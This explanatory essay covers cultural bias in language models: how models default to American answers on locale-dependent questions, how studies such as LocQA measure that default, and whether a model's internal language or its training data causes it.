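# Cultural bias in language models and whether a model's internal language shapes the culture of its answers

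## Background: questions whose answer depends on the country

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is culturally biased if it tends to answer from the standpoint of one country or culture when the user has given no reason to prefer it. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2, a model released by the American company Meta in 2023, a Japanese sentence with a gap, meaning "The official language of our country is _." Llama 2 filled the gap with 英語, the Japanese word for English.

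Most people reading that sentence in Japanese would take "our country" to be Japan and write 日本語, Japanese. Llama 2 answers in good Japanese but gives a fact about another country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) distinguish fluency (writing well in a language) from localization (tying the answer to the place where its speakers live). They argue that most multilingual tests don't separate the two.

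The gap sentence is a locale-dependent question, meaning that its correct answer depends on the country. Other examples are questions about the emergency phone number, the end of the tax year, the highest mountain and the month school starts. People ask such questions without naming the country because it is obvious to them. The model then has to choose a country or ask which one the user means. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that language models tend to avoid clarification questions and so make wrong assumptions about what people want.

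The American default is a model's tendency to give the answer for the United States when nothing in the question points to that country. The Llama 2 case is a slightly ambiguous example, since "English" would also fit Britain or Australia. A model that names Denali as the highest mountain is a clearer example.

The language of a question is some evidence about which country is meant, but the strength of that evidence varies by language. Japanese is strong evidence for Japan. French is weaker evidence, because Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where it is an official language, including Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and their laws and measurements differ. The term "locale" therefore refers to a country or region together with a language spoken there, so French in Haiti and French in France are different locales.

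### How a model arrives at a word

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a long answer. The model answers questions because answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from.

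The pieces are called tokens. They are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which often has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries. Developers usually build the list by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. The sample is mostly English, so common English words get a token each, while words in other languages tend to be split into several. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In Chinese and Japanese, even a single character can be split. When Zhong and colleagues had models translate a French word into the Chinese 准备 ("preparation"), the first token of the answer was just one of the three bytes that encode the first character. Such a fragment belongs to no particular language, which makes it harder to work out what language a model uses internally.

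Before anything else happens, the program replaces each token with a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual number of layers at between 12 and 96, with more in some recent models. No layer replaces the vector outright. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that what travels upward is a running total. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer makes two additions:

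$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$h = x' + \text{feedforward}(x')$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $h$ is the output vector. Attention is the only part that brings in information from other words in the text. It can add information to the vector at the gap in the Japanese sentence, such as that the sentence is about a country and that the missing word should be a language. The feedforward part processes each position separately. The vector mostly represents the token the model has just read in the early layers, and mostly represents the next token by the late layers.

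After the last layer the program turns the vector into probabilities. It multiplies $h$ by a large table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which yields one score $u_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only two tokens, 英語 with a score of 5 and 日本語 with a score of 4. The softmax would give them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. If the program always takes the most likely token, the user sees 英語 and cannot tell that the right answer, 日本語, was a fairly close second.

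The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can run this final step early, on a middle layer, and see which words come out. This method is called the logit lens.

### What training puts into the model

The model's weights, the numbers that govern these computations, come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. The model learns facts as a by-product. If it reliably completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it has learned something about Virginia Woolf. It learns facts tied to a country in the same way. If most sentences about phoning for help continue with 911, the model learns to continue them with 911,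 even if nobody intended that. Jurafsky and Martin warn that authors from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text, and that this skews what models produce.

Developers seldom publish how much of their training text is in each language. Meta did for Llama 2, and *MEXA* (2024), a method for evaluating English-centric models in other languages, reprints the table. English made up 89.7% of the text, roughly 900 times the share of Japanese (0.1%). The table lists another 8.38%, mainly program code, as unknown. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a study of what models know about different countries, puts all non-English languages combined at about 2%.

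Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its language mix is a poor guide to every model since. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the mix for several later models by having each write 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each text. English made up 92.3% of the texts from Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Qwen 3, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, where most of the rest were in Chinese. English made up 43% of a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The models' output is only indirect evidence of what was in their training data. For Llama 2, whose output can be checked against Meta's table, the two rankings of languages agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.77 for the smaller version and 0.80 for the larger, where 1 is perfect agreement). English still dominates,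 though by less than before in some model families.

These language percentages also don't measure how many sentences are about the United States, which is what we would want to know. People in India and Nigeria write web pages in English, and many Japanese pages are about Hollywood.

After pretraining, a language model is a base model, which only continues text. When researchers gave an early GPT model the line "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued with "The small dog crossed the road." To turn a base model into an assistant, developers use instruction tuning, which trains it further on tens or hundreds of thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. The model still predicts the next token, but now learns only from the tokens of the response. In preference alignment, which usually follows, people or other models compare two responses, and training pushes the model toward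 the preferred one. Someone wrote those responses and someone judged them, so one country's assumptions could also enter at these stages.

Researchers test base models and assistants differently. A base model needs a sentence to complete, often after a few worked examples, which is why the Japanese sentence has a gap. Researchers can ask an assistant the question directly, but it may well give the answers for two or three countries at once, which is harder to score than a single word.

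Many recent models also go through reasoning training, which rewards them for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. They learn to write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, and their language may differ from the user's.

### Four languages in one exchange

Suppose a woman in Geneva asks an assistant, in French, for the highest mountain in "our country". She wants the reply in Chinese so she can forward it to a friend. The developer has set the assistant to write its reasoning in Japanese, and the most likely words in its middle layers are English.

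| | Where it is found | In the Geneva example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | The user's question | French |
| Reasoning language | The steps the model writes before it answers | Japanese |
| Output language | The answer | Chinese |
| Internal language | The vectors in the middle layers, read out as vocabulary | English |

The combination is contrived, but researchers have produced each of its mismatches separately. When Zhong and colleagues had Llama 2 translate from French to Chinese, its middle layers favoured the English fragment "prepar". Takase and Honda gave models school mathematics problems in eleven languages, including French, with worked examples that led the models to reason in English, Chinese or Japanese.

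The right answer for the woman in Geneva is the Dufourspitze, but none of the four languages suggests it on its own. French suggests Mont Blanc, Japanese Mount Fuji, Chinese Everest, and English perhaps Denali. The model has to get the country from something other than the language, or guess.

People confuse reasoning language and internal language more often than any other pair of these terms, partly because the literature uses "thinking" for both. When Takase and Honda write of a model thinking in English, they mean the steps it writes out. Zhong and colleagues use "think" in their title to refer to the model's layers, and they call the language they find there latent language. Written reasoning is ordinary text, so anyone with access to it can see what language it is in. Researchers have to infer the internal language from vectors, and the question of what it is arises even for a model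 that writes no reasoning. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had Llama 3.1 continue a French sentence about a boat. The output was also in French, but before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", its layers favoured the English words "water", "lake" and "sun". This did not happen with small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

Models usually answer in the language of the prompt, though Schut and colleagues note that they sometimes continue in English when the prompt is in another language. The output language doesn't establish what happens inside the model. Llama 2 wrote its answer to the official-language question in Japanese, but the answer was still "English".

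### Content and carrier

One question is how American content gets into a model's answers to questions that never mention the United States. A narrower and more contested question is whether the model's internal language causes this.

One explanation is that a model's internal language does shape the culture of its answers. The model converts a Japanese question into something close to English, and in that form it most easily retrieves American facts. Zhong and colleagues lean toward this explanation based on their Japanese experiments. If they are right, getting a model to work internally in Japanese should make its answers more culturally Japanese, even if it learns no new facts about Japan.

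A rival explanation is that the internal language does not determine which country's answer the model gives. Training text contains far more about the United States than about most other places, so the model would favor American facts however it represents the question internally. A model might also have learned the local fact but infer the wrong country for the user. More local training text would address the first problem and better inference of the user's country would address the second, while changing the internal language would do little for either.

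These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at a model like Llama 2, because training mostly on English text could produce both the English in its middle layers and the American facts in its answers, even if neither causes the other. Comparing it with a model trained on much more Japanese doesn't separate the explanations either. That model's training data probably also contains more facts about Japan, so any improvement in its answers could come from the language or the facts.

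## What makes an answer culturally appropriate

Before researchers can test these explanations, they have to decide which answer counts as right. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the colour of most pumpkins there. "Orange" is true of American pumpkins, but it is a poor answer because most people who ask the question in Japanese have Japanese pumpkins in mind.

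Veselovsky and colleagues note that Japanese speakers learning English often say that a pumpkin is green, but say orange if the question is about America. Psychologists call this carryover of first-language associations a semantic accent. Matsuki, Hino and Jared (2020), in *Understanding semantic accents in Japanese–English bilinguals*, found that such associations shifted more with immersion in the other culture than with skill in its language. So even in people, language only partly determines which color they associate with a pumpkin.

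Research on culture in language models seldom defines culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers and found no explicit definition in any of them. Each paper uses a group of people and a kind of content to stand in for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues call these demographic proxies (country, language, religion) and semantic proxies (food, kinship terms, values). A test about festivals in Indonesia uses one of each. In a later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% of papers used language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% used geography.

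Veselovsky and colleagues define culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a group, and cultural localization as fitting an answer to the norms, values and context that the prompt language implies. They don't argue for using the prompt language as the standard, and they concede that language is a "noisy proxy" for culture.

Locale-dependent questions, such as what number to call in an emergency, need a narrower definition because their answers depend on the country rather than on beliefs or traditions. For these questions, bias means favouring one country's answers more than the evidence in the prompt justifies. A single answer can't establish this. When a question about the legal drinking age is asked in Indonesian, "21" is the right answer, but it is also the American one, so it doesn't show which country the model favoured.

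### Four faults

"Cultural bias" covers at least four faults, which need different remedies. The simplest is a false statement about a named country. For example, a user says she lives in Mexico and asks what the currency is, and the model answers the US dollar. This is an ordinary factual error, although a pattern of such errors that leans toward America would also be a bias.

A model can also assume the wrong country when the user names none. In one example from Mor-Lan and colleagues, the model was asked in French when the constitution was signed, and it gave the date of the US Constitution, September 17, 1787. The date is correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem. The internal-language explanation fits this fault most naturally, because the word "Japan" would survive a conversion into something like English, but the hint given by writing in Japanese might not.

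Adding needless American information to a correct answer is a milder fault. Mor-Lan and colleagues cite a reply to a question in Korean about the user's international phone code. It gave Korea's +82 but also listed +1 for the United States and Canada and +81 for Japan. A Korean in Los Angeles might find the extra codes useful. Most Koreans don't need them, but including them does far less harm than giving the wrong constitution. A test that counts every mention of the American answer scores both faults the same.

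The last fault is stereotyping, which can occur even when an answer has the right country and no false statements. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write short stories from 24 prompts, 30 times each, with and without a line saying where the user lived. With that line, the stories became more alike, and a language model acting as judge rated them more stereotyped. Similarity rose slightly for GPT-4o (from 0.317 to 0.324) and more for Google's Gemma 2 9B (from 0.337 to 0.368). Stating the user's country can therefore correct an answer that has the wrong country but also make it more stereotyped. Adilazuarda and colleagues borrow a distinction from anthropology that may help explain this. A thin description reports from outside how a group behaves, while a thick one includes the group's own account of why. A model that has only thin descriptions of Turkey may well put the same few customs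 into every Turkish story.

### The argument for following the prompt language

A model should answer for the place where people speak the prompt language, so it should say "green" to someone who writes in Japanese. Users rarely state their country, but the language they write in is evidence of it, and a model should use the evidence it has. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that every prompt has a language, while details such as the user's health system are often missing.

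The premise about users is plausible, but Veselovsky and colleagues assume it rather than count how often real users name a country. Prompts may also contain other clues. When they put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, city or currency, the models gave local answers far more often. The product can also supply the country, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the language. For example, OpenAI's *our approach to localization* describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

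Users sometimes mention their country without naming it, as in "our country". In the sentence that Zhong and colleagues gave Llama 2, "our" refers to whoever wrote the sentence, and someone writing in Japanese is probably in Japan, so "Japanese" is a reasonable completion for a base model. An assistant has no country to share with the user, so "our country" can only mean the user's. A question about "your country" has no literal answer, unless one counts the country of the company that made the model. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their question writers to avoid both phrases because they suggest a human respondent.

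How strongly a language points to a country depends on how many users live there and how likely they are to write in that language:

$$P(\text{country} \mid \text{language}) \propto P(\text{language} \mid \text{country}) \times P(\text{country})$$

Here $P(\text{country})$ is the share of all the model's users who live in that country. If 600 of 1,000 prompts in French come from France and 10 from Haiti, a model that always answers for France will be right for the 600, more than if it always answered for any other country. But it will be wrong for the 10 from Haiti, except where the two countries' answers coincide. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that real models lean the same way, with France over-represented in answers to questions in French and Haiti under-represented.

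Spanish raises a different difficulty, because the United States is also a Spanish-speaking locale. Mor-Lan and colleagues include it among the 20 locales in their test because they looked for countries with at least a million native speakers. For a question in Spanish about the emergency number, "911" is right in the United States and Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. An American answer in Spanish may therefore be a reasonable guess, or may happen to be correct for another Spanish-speaking country.

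The argument is weakest for English. Someone who lives in Osaka and writes to an assistant in English gives almost no sign of being in Japan, and a model that follows the prompt language will answer for an English-speaking country. People do write to chatbots in languages they don't use at home. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, studied 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu. Most named Papiamentu as their language with family (74%) and friends (83%), but two-thirds named English for AI. English also dominated their conversations with a chatbot, even about local food and traditions, where Papiamentu and Spanish together made up 24% of messages. The sample is small, and the chatbot opened in English, which probably raised the share of English messages. Still, a model that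 inferred where these students lived from their use of English would have placed most of them in the wrong country.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. Under every set of instructions, US rules appeared in less than 6% of replies to Chinese prompts, whether the models were American or Chinese.

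For legal and administrative questions in Chinese, these models almost never defaulted to the United States. They largely did what the argument recommends, which suits a user in Shanghai but gives a Chinese-speaking immigrant in Chicago the wrong country's rules. English speakers outside the United States have the opposite problem. Wang and Suresh cite a news report about accountants in Canada who had to correct AI tax guidance that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers.

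The remaining premise, that a model should use the evidence it has, is hard to dispute, but language is weak evidence of the relevant culture compared with a direct statement. People often ask about other cultures in their own language, as when a Spanish speaker asks about tea in China (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*). The model can also be told who the user is. In an example from Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, the model has been told that the user is British, which is better evidence than the language of the question, yet it answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

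The harm a wrong guess could do matters too. A tourist who gets the wrong pumpkin colour loses nothing, but one who gets the wrong emergency number may come to serious harm. The argument therefore supports using the prompt language to choose a country only when nothing more specific is available, the language points clearly to one country and a mistake would do little harm. By that rule, it is fair to mark answers to Japanese questions against the facts for Japan, but not to mark answers to Spanish questions against the facts for Spain alone.

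### Other norms and their costs

Following the prompt language is one of several policies a developer could adopt. The table applies each to the pumpkin question in Japanese.

| Policy | Reply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the prompt language | Green | Wrong for many Japanese speakers abroad |
| Give the same answer in every language | Orange for everyone, or green for everyone | One country's answer goes to all users |
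| Ask the user | Which country do you mean? | Delay and effort |
| List several countries | Green in Japan, orange in America | Length, and the user's country may be missing |
| State the assumption | In Japan, mostly green | The user has to notice the first two words |

Giving the same answer in every language is right for facts that don't vary, such as how a drug works in the body. It is also right when the user's country is known, since a British user is still British when writing in Spanish. But when the answer depends on the country and the user's country is unknown, it means giving everyone one country's answer. Resck and colleagues observe that a model could give a Mexican user the US answer in every language and still be consistent.

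Medicine has both kinds of question. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises women in India on sexual and reproductive health. A benchmark built on Western clinical norms marked down its dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States. Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether the language of a medical question should influence the answer. About four in five anthropologists said it should, while 61% of language technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals preferred the same answer in every language. Respondents had to choose between two general positions, so the survey can't show whether they would treat drug mechanisms and national screening guidelines differently.

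Developers can also combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, allows localization but bars it from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law.

Asking the user avoids a wrong guess, and Wang and Suresh recommend it for taxes, labour law and other matters where the rules differ by country. They acknowledge that frequent questions add friction, especially for newcomers who don't yet know a country's official terms. In an emergency, even one question may be too many. Tests can also penalize this caution. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked models which of two names or two cities was more likely, without giving a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. They recorded these refusals as failures to produce a valid answer. But when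 an English prompt asks which name is common "here", declining to choose is arguably the best reply.

Some models already list several countries when they aren't told to be brief. In Wang and Suresh's test, the Chinese models did so in 61% of their replies to English prompts without added instructions, and the American models in 35%. A list is more likely to include a user's own country, but it takes longer to read and will still leave some countries out. The choice of countries can also be biased. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that as instruction tuning led models to list more answers, the American answer appeared more often.

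Wang and Suresh also suggest that a model that must answer before it knows the country should state its assumption at the start. Neither they nor Bui and colleagues tested which policy serves users best, so the argument for this one is that a stated assumption is quick to read. A Japanese speaker in California who reads "In Japan, mostly green" can tell at once that the answer describes pumpkins somewhere else.

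## How American answers become the default

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA to test how models answer when a user names no country. It has 44 questions whose answers depend on the locale, such as when the fiscal year starts, what shape a stop sign has and who the first minister of defence was. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for 49 locales. A second annotator checked each of the 2,156 answers. The translations had to be as vague about the country as the originals. In Hebrew, for example, the annotators used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have revealed that the question was about Israel.

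The number of locales each language has affects the scores. Spanish has 20, English and French have 7 each, and German has 3. Chinese, Indonesian, Korean and Portuguese have 2 each, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have 1 each.

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave the questions to 32 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without instructions or multiple-choice options. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recorded which of the known answers each reply presented as correct. Its judgments matched those of human readers in 92% of a sample of 80. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, produced almost the same US-bias scores (a correlation of 0.99).

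### Measuring the American default

Simply counting American answers would overstate the bias, because other countries share many of them. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap that already exists in the facts:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

$P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the share of correct local answers that match the US answer, counted over all the questions and all the locales of the language. The final score is the average of the separate scores for the 11 languages other than English.

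Suppose an invented language has two locales and a test has three questions, which gives six local answers. One of the six matches the American answer, so the expected share is 1/6, or 0.17. The model's replies include the American answer to two of the three questions, so the observed share is 0.67. The US bias is 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50. A model that picked one of the two locales at random for each question, and answered correctly for it, would have a US bias of zero on average.

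In LocQA, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies, compared with an expected 26%, which gives an average bias score of 0.24. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4.

In the most common and mildest form of the bias, which Mor-Lan and colleagues call intrusion, models gave a correct local answer and added the American one, as with the Korean phone codes. This happened in 17.5% of replies. In another 8.7% (selection), several answers were valid and models preferred the one that matches the American answer, as with "911" in Spanish. In 6.5% (erasure), the American answer replaced the local one, as with the French question about the constitution. In a further 1.4% (framing), models used the United States or English as a point of comparison. For example, when asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, one model answered for Spanish and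 then for English. The remaining American answers, about 16% of replies, coincided with the local answer.

Half of all replies contained the American answer, but only about one in fifteen gave it instead of a local one. Selection can also mislead people, as "911" would in Spain.

The bias also varied by topic.

| Topic | US answer observed | US answer expected | US bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
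| Language | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Leisure and culture | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The first row is the most informative because it covers currencies, phone codes, founding dates and similar facts, on which countries seldom agree by chance. Models gave the American answer to these questions about four times as often as expected. The low score for law is less informative because that group has only a few questions, and some of them, such as whether carrying pepper spray is illegal, have a yes-or-no answer that many countries share with the United States.

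### Large and small countries

A second score, regional bias, covers the countries that share a language. For each country $c$, it divides the country's share of the matches in a model's replies by its share of the correct answers in the data:

$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

Suppose two countries share a language but have different answers to each of ten questions, and a model gives the first country's answer to eight and the second's to two. The countries' shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing each by 0.5, the share under even treatment, gives scores of 1.6 and 0.4. A score above 1 means the model over-represents the country.

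In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. Countries with larger populations tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.64), but the effect levelled off, and a country with ten times as many speakers scored only about 0.19 higher. Population explained 41% of the variation between locales, so other influences, such as how much each country publishes online, could also matter.

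A model that guesses where its users live would produce roughly this pattern. Such guessing is a harder explanation to apply to the American answers to questions in Korean or Hebrew, because LocQA does not include the United States as a locale for either language.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also repeated the test with prompts that named the country, such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and the models still gave some American answers. Among models that got more than 70% right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes (a correlation of 0.64). Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the American answers.

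That conclusion is plausible, but the American share of mistakes can rise even as the number of American mistakes falls. Suppose one model makes 40 mistakes, 4 of them American, and a better one makes 10, 3 of them American. The American share triples from 10% to 30%, while the number drops from 4 to 3. The correlation means that American mistakes disappear more slowly than other kinds, not that better models make more of them.

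### A problem with lists

The US-bias score works better for models that give one answer than for models that give several, because the expected share assumes a single answer.

Of the seven French-speaking locales in LocQA, only Canada shares the phone code +1 with the United States. If a model is asked for the international phone code in French and correctly lists all seven codes, its reply includes +1, so the observed value is 1 and the expected value is 1/7. The question adds 0.86 to the bias before averaging, although nothing in the reply is wrong or unnecessary. In Spanish, every complete list contains the American answer because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales.

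Partial lists have the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales share the American answer, and a model lists the answers for five locales drawn at random. The chance that the list includes the American answer is

$$1 - \binom{16}{5} \Big/ \binom{20}{5} \approx 0.72$$

The expected share is only 0.20, so this model would score 0.52 without favouring the United States at all.

None of this can happen in Japanese or the other languages with a single locale. A complete list for Japanese covers only one country, so if a reply also contains a different American answer, the model has added it from outside that country.

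The breakdown of replies gives a rough estimate of how much lists inflate the average. Intrusion and erasure together make up 24% of replies. If these categories contain only American answers that are wrong everywhere the language is spoken, as the Korean and French examples suggest, they add 0.24 to the score, which is the entire average bias. The other American answers, in 26% of replies, would then be no more common than chance predicts. The list problem would therefore be small, or canceled out by other replies. However, the definitions leave unclear where a correct Spanish list containing "911" belongs, so the estimate could be off.

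The list problem matters more for another result. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and counted the valid answers each gave per question. The more tuning increased this count, the more it increased US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. Much of this correlation may be built into the measures, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that models choose the United States when they lengthen a list. The count covers answers valid for "some locale". If that includes the United States, each American answer a model adds raises both the count and the measured bias. Correct lists in Spanish or French also raise both. A very high correlation would therefore be unsurprising even if models drew their extra answers evenly from many countries.

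The result makes it likely that tuned models score higher because they list more answers. It doesn't show whether their lists favour the United States, and LocQA has no matching score for any other country. The Korean reply about phone codes included Japan's +81 as well as America's +1, so a "Japan bias" might also rise with tuning. Calculating a score for Japan, and repeating the correlation for the four languages with a single locale, would do much to settle the question.

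Replies that give no definite answer lower a model's US bias score. The judge found no recognizable answer in 18.2% of replies, ranging from 5% to 51% across models, and models that gave fewer concrete answers scored lower. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left these replies out, the models ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81). Still, a score near zero can come from good localization, asking the user which country they mean, or answers that are wrong for every country.

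### Tests that avoid the problem

Telling a model to give a single answer stops it from giving a list. Wang and Suresh did this in their study of legal and administrative topics. One bilingual reader, who didn't know which model had written each reply, labelled all 2,520 by hand. The seven models included GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5, which are newer than the GPT and Qwen models in LocQA. The contrast between English and Chinese prompts held for all seven models.

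Under 6% of the Chinese replies contained American rules, close to LocQA's 6.5% erasure rate across 11 languages. The tests differ too much for the similarity to mean much, but both suggest that models seldom replace a local answer outright with an American one. Chinese may be an easy case, however, because China is a single, very large country with a vast amount of text about its own institutions. A study of two languages can't show whether Indonesian or Hebrew speakers fare as well.

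Results differ again for open-ended writing. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about subjects such as "a person having dinner", with no country mentioned in the prompt. They extracted the dishes, books, songs and other items from the texts and looked up each item's country of origin in Wikidata, a public database. In Llama 3's Japanese texts, 8.9% of the items were Japanese and 0.3% American. In Hindi, the shares were much closer, at 4.4% Indian and 3.2% American. In English, 3.8% of the items were Italian and 0.4% American.

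Zhao and colleagues conclude that "a general bias to Western culture" is too simple a description. Their method probably understates American influence, because it counts pizza as Italian even in a story set in Ohio. Most items, such as rice, had no link to any of the countries. But the results for Japanese are hard to reconcile with a model that defaults to American answers whenever the user doesn't specify a country. The American default seems stronger for facts about states and institutions than for what people eat and read.

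### What the training text contributes

The default most likely comes from the text that models learn from, most of which is in English. To see how much of that English is American, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched six collections of pretraining text for 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, such as different spellings of the same word. The American share of spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For differences in vocabulary, it ranged from 61% to 75%.

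Like the language percentages, these figures don't measure what the text is about. But much of the English-speaking world outside the United States, including India, Nigeria and Australia, uses British spelling. If all those countries together supply only about a quarter of the spellings, writers who use American English probably supply most of the text and most of the unstated assumptions about which country's emergency number or tax year is meant.

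The amount of text in the local language matters too. Takase and Honda compared Japanese and international models on three tests of knowledge about Japan. Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), was trained on an estimated 2.3 trillion Japanese tokens. The instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 is more than ten times larger, but its base model was trained on only about 144 billion. Sarashina scored 52.0 and 68.2 on two of the tests, against Qwen's 26.8 and 49.9, and Qwen was slightly ahead on the third. Qwen also did much better at mathematics problems in Japanese (76.0 against 60.4). Across all the models they compared, knowledge of Japan rose with the computation used to train on Japanese text, while mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese rose with total computation. English-centric models trained further on Japanese, such as Swallow, followed the same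 trend.

A model trained mostly on English can become very good at reasoning in Japanese and still have learned little about Japan. But missing facts don't fully explain why models default to American answers. Larger models usually store more local facts, yet in LocQA they had higher US bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. These models may have learned the Japanese answer and still not give it.

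Some apparent Western bias comes more from how a language is written than from how much text there is. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) asked models to pick out names of places, people and dishes from Arabic posts and their English translations. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 correctly identified 96% of Western places but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, the gap almost disappeared (99.9% versus 98.6%).

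Scarce text can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy dropped for the most frequent Arab names, those that appear more than a million times in a large sample of Arabic web pages. Many of these names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", for example, is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". Western names in Arabic script seldom have a second meaning. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds to the problem by giving very common words a single token whatever they mean in context. Models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token. Arabic also shares its script with Persian and Urdu, so an Arab name can look like a word in another language. One Moroccan town has the same spelling as the Persian word for "weight".

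Naous and Xu tested whether models recognize a name already in the text, so this cause can't explain why a model gives the date of the American constitution. But a measured preference for Western names may partly reflect difficulty recognizing Arabic ones. More Arabic text wouldn't necessarily fix that difficulty, which can be explained without the volume of American text or the model's internal language.

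### What tuning adds

To see how bias changes after pretraining, Mor-Lan and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of about a dozen open models. They first gave both versions three worked examples with answers that are true everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4. US bias was higher after tuning in every model family. Regional bias usually fell, because a tuned model that lists several Spanish-speaking countries represents the smaller ones better.

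The comparison can't isolate instruction tuning from the preference alignment that often follows it, because it includes only two versions of each model. It also can't distinguish between two possible mechanisms. People may have rewarded long, inclusive replies, which have more room for an American answer, or the example responses may themselves have had American content. Nayeem and Rafiei found American forms ahead in all 21 public tuning datasets they examined, with 76% of occurrences overall and 81% in the datasets on preferences and safety. This is consistent with the second mechanism but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would tune the same base model twice, once with responses by Americans and once with responses by, for example, Indians.

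An experiment by Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, comes closer to separating the two mechanisms, because its test is multiple-choice and a model can't raise its score by giving longer lists. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B base model on 6,000 English requests and responses plus machine translations of them into six languages. Translation leaves a response's assumptions in place, so a tip to call 911 keeps the same number in Greek. The effect of the training was small. Accuracy on questions about everyday local life fell from 47.6% to 46.9%, and when one of the options was the answer for the United States or Britain, the model chose it more often than before.

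### Sharing knowledge between languages

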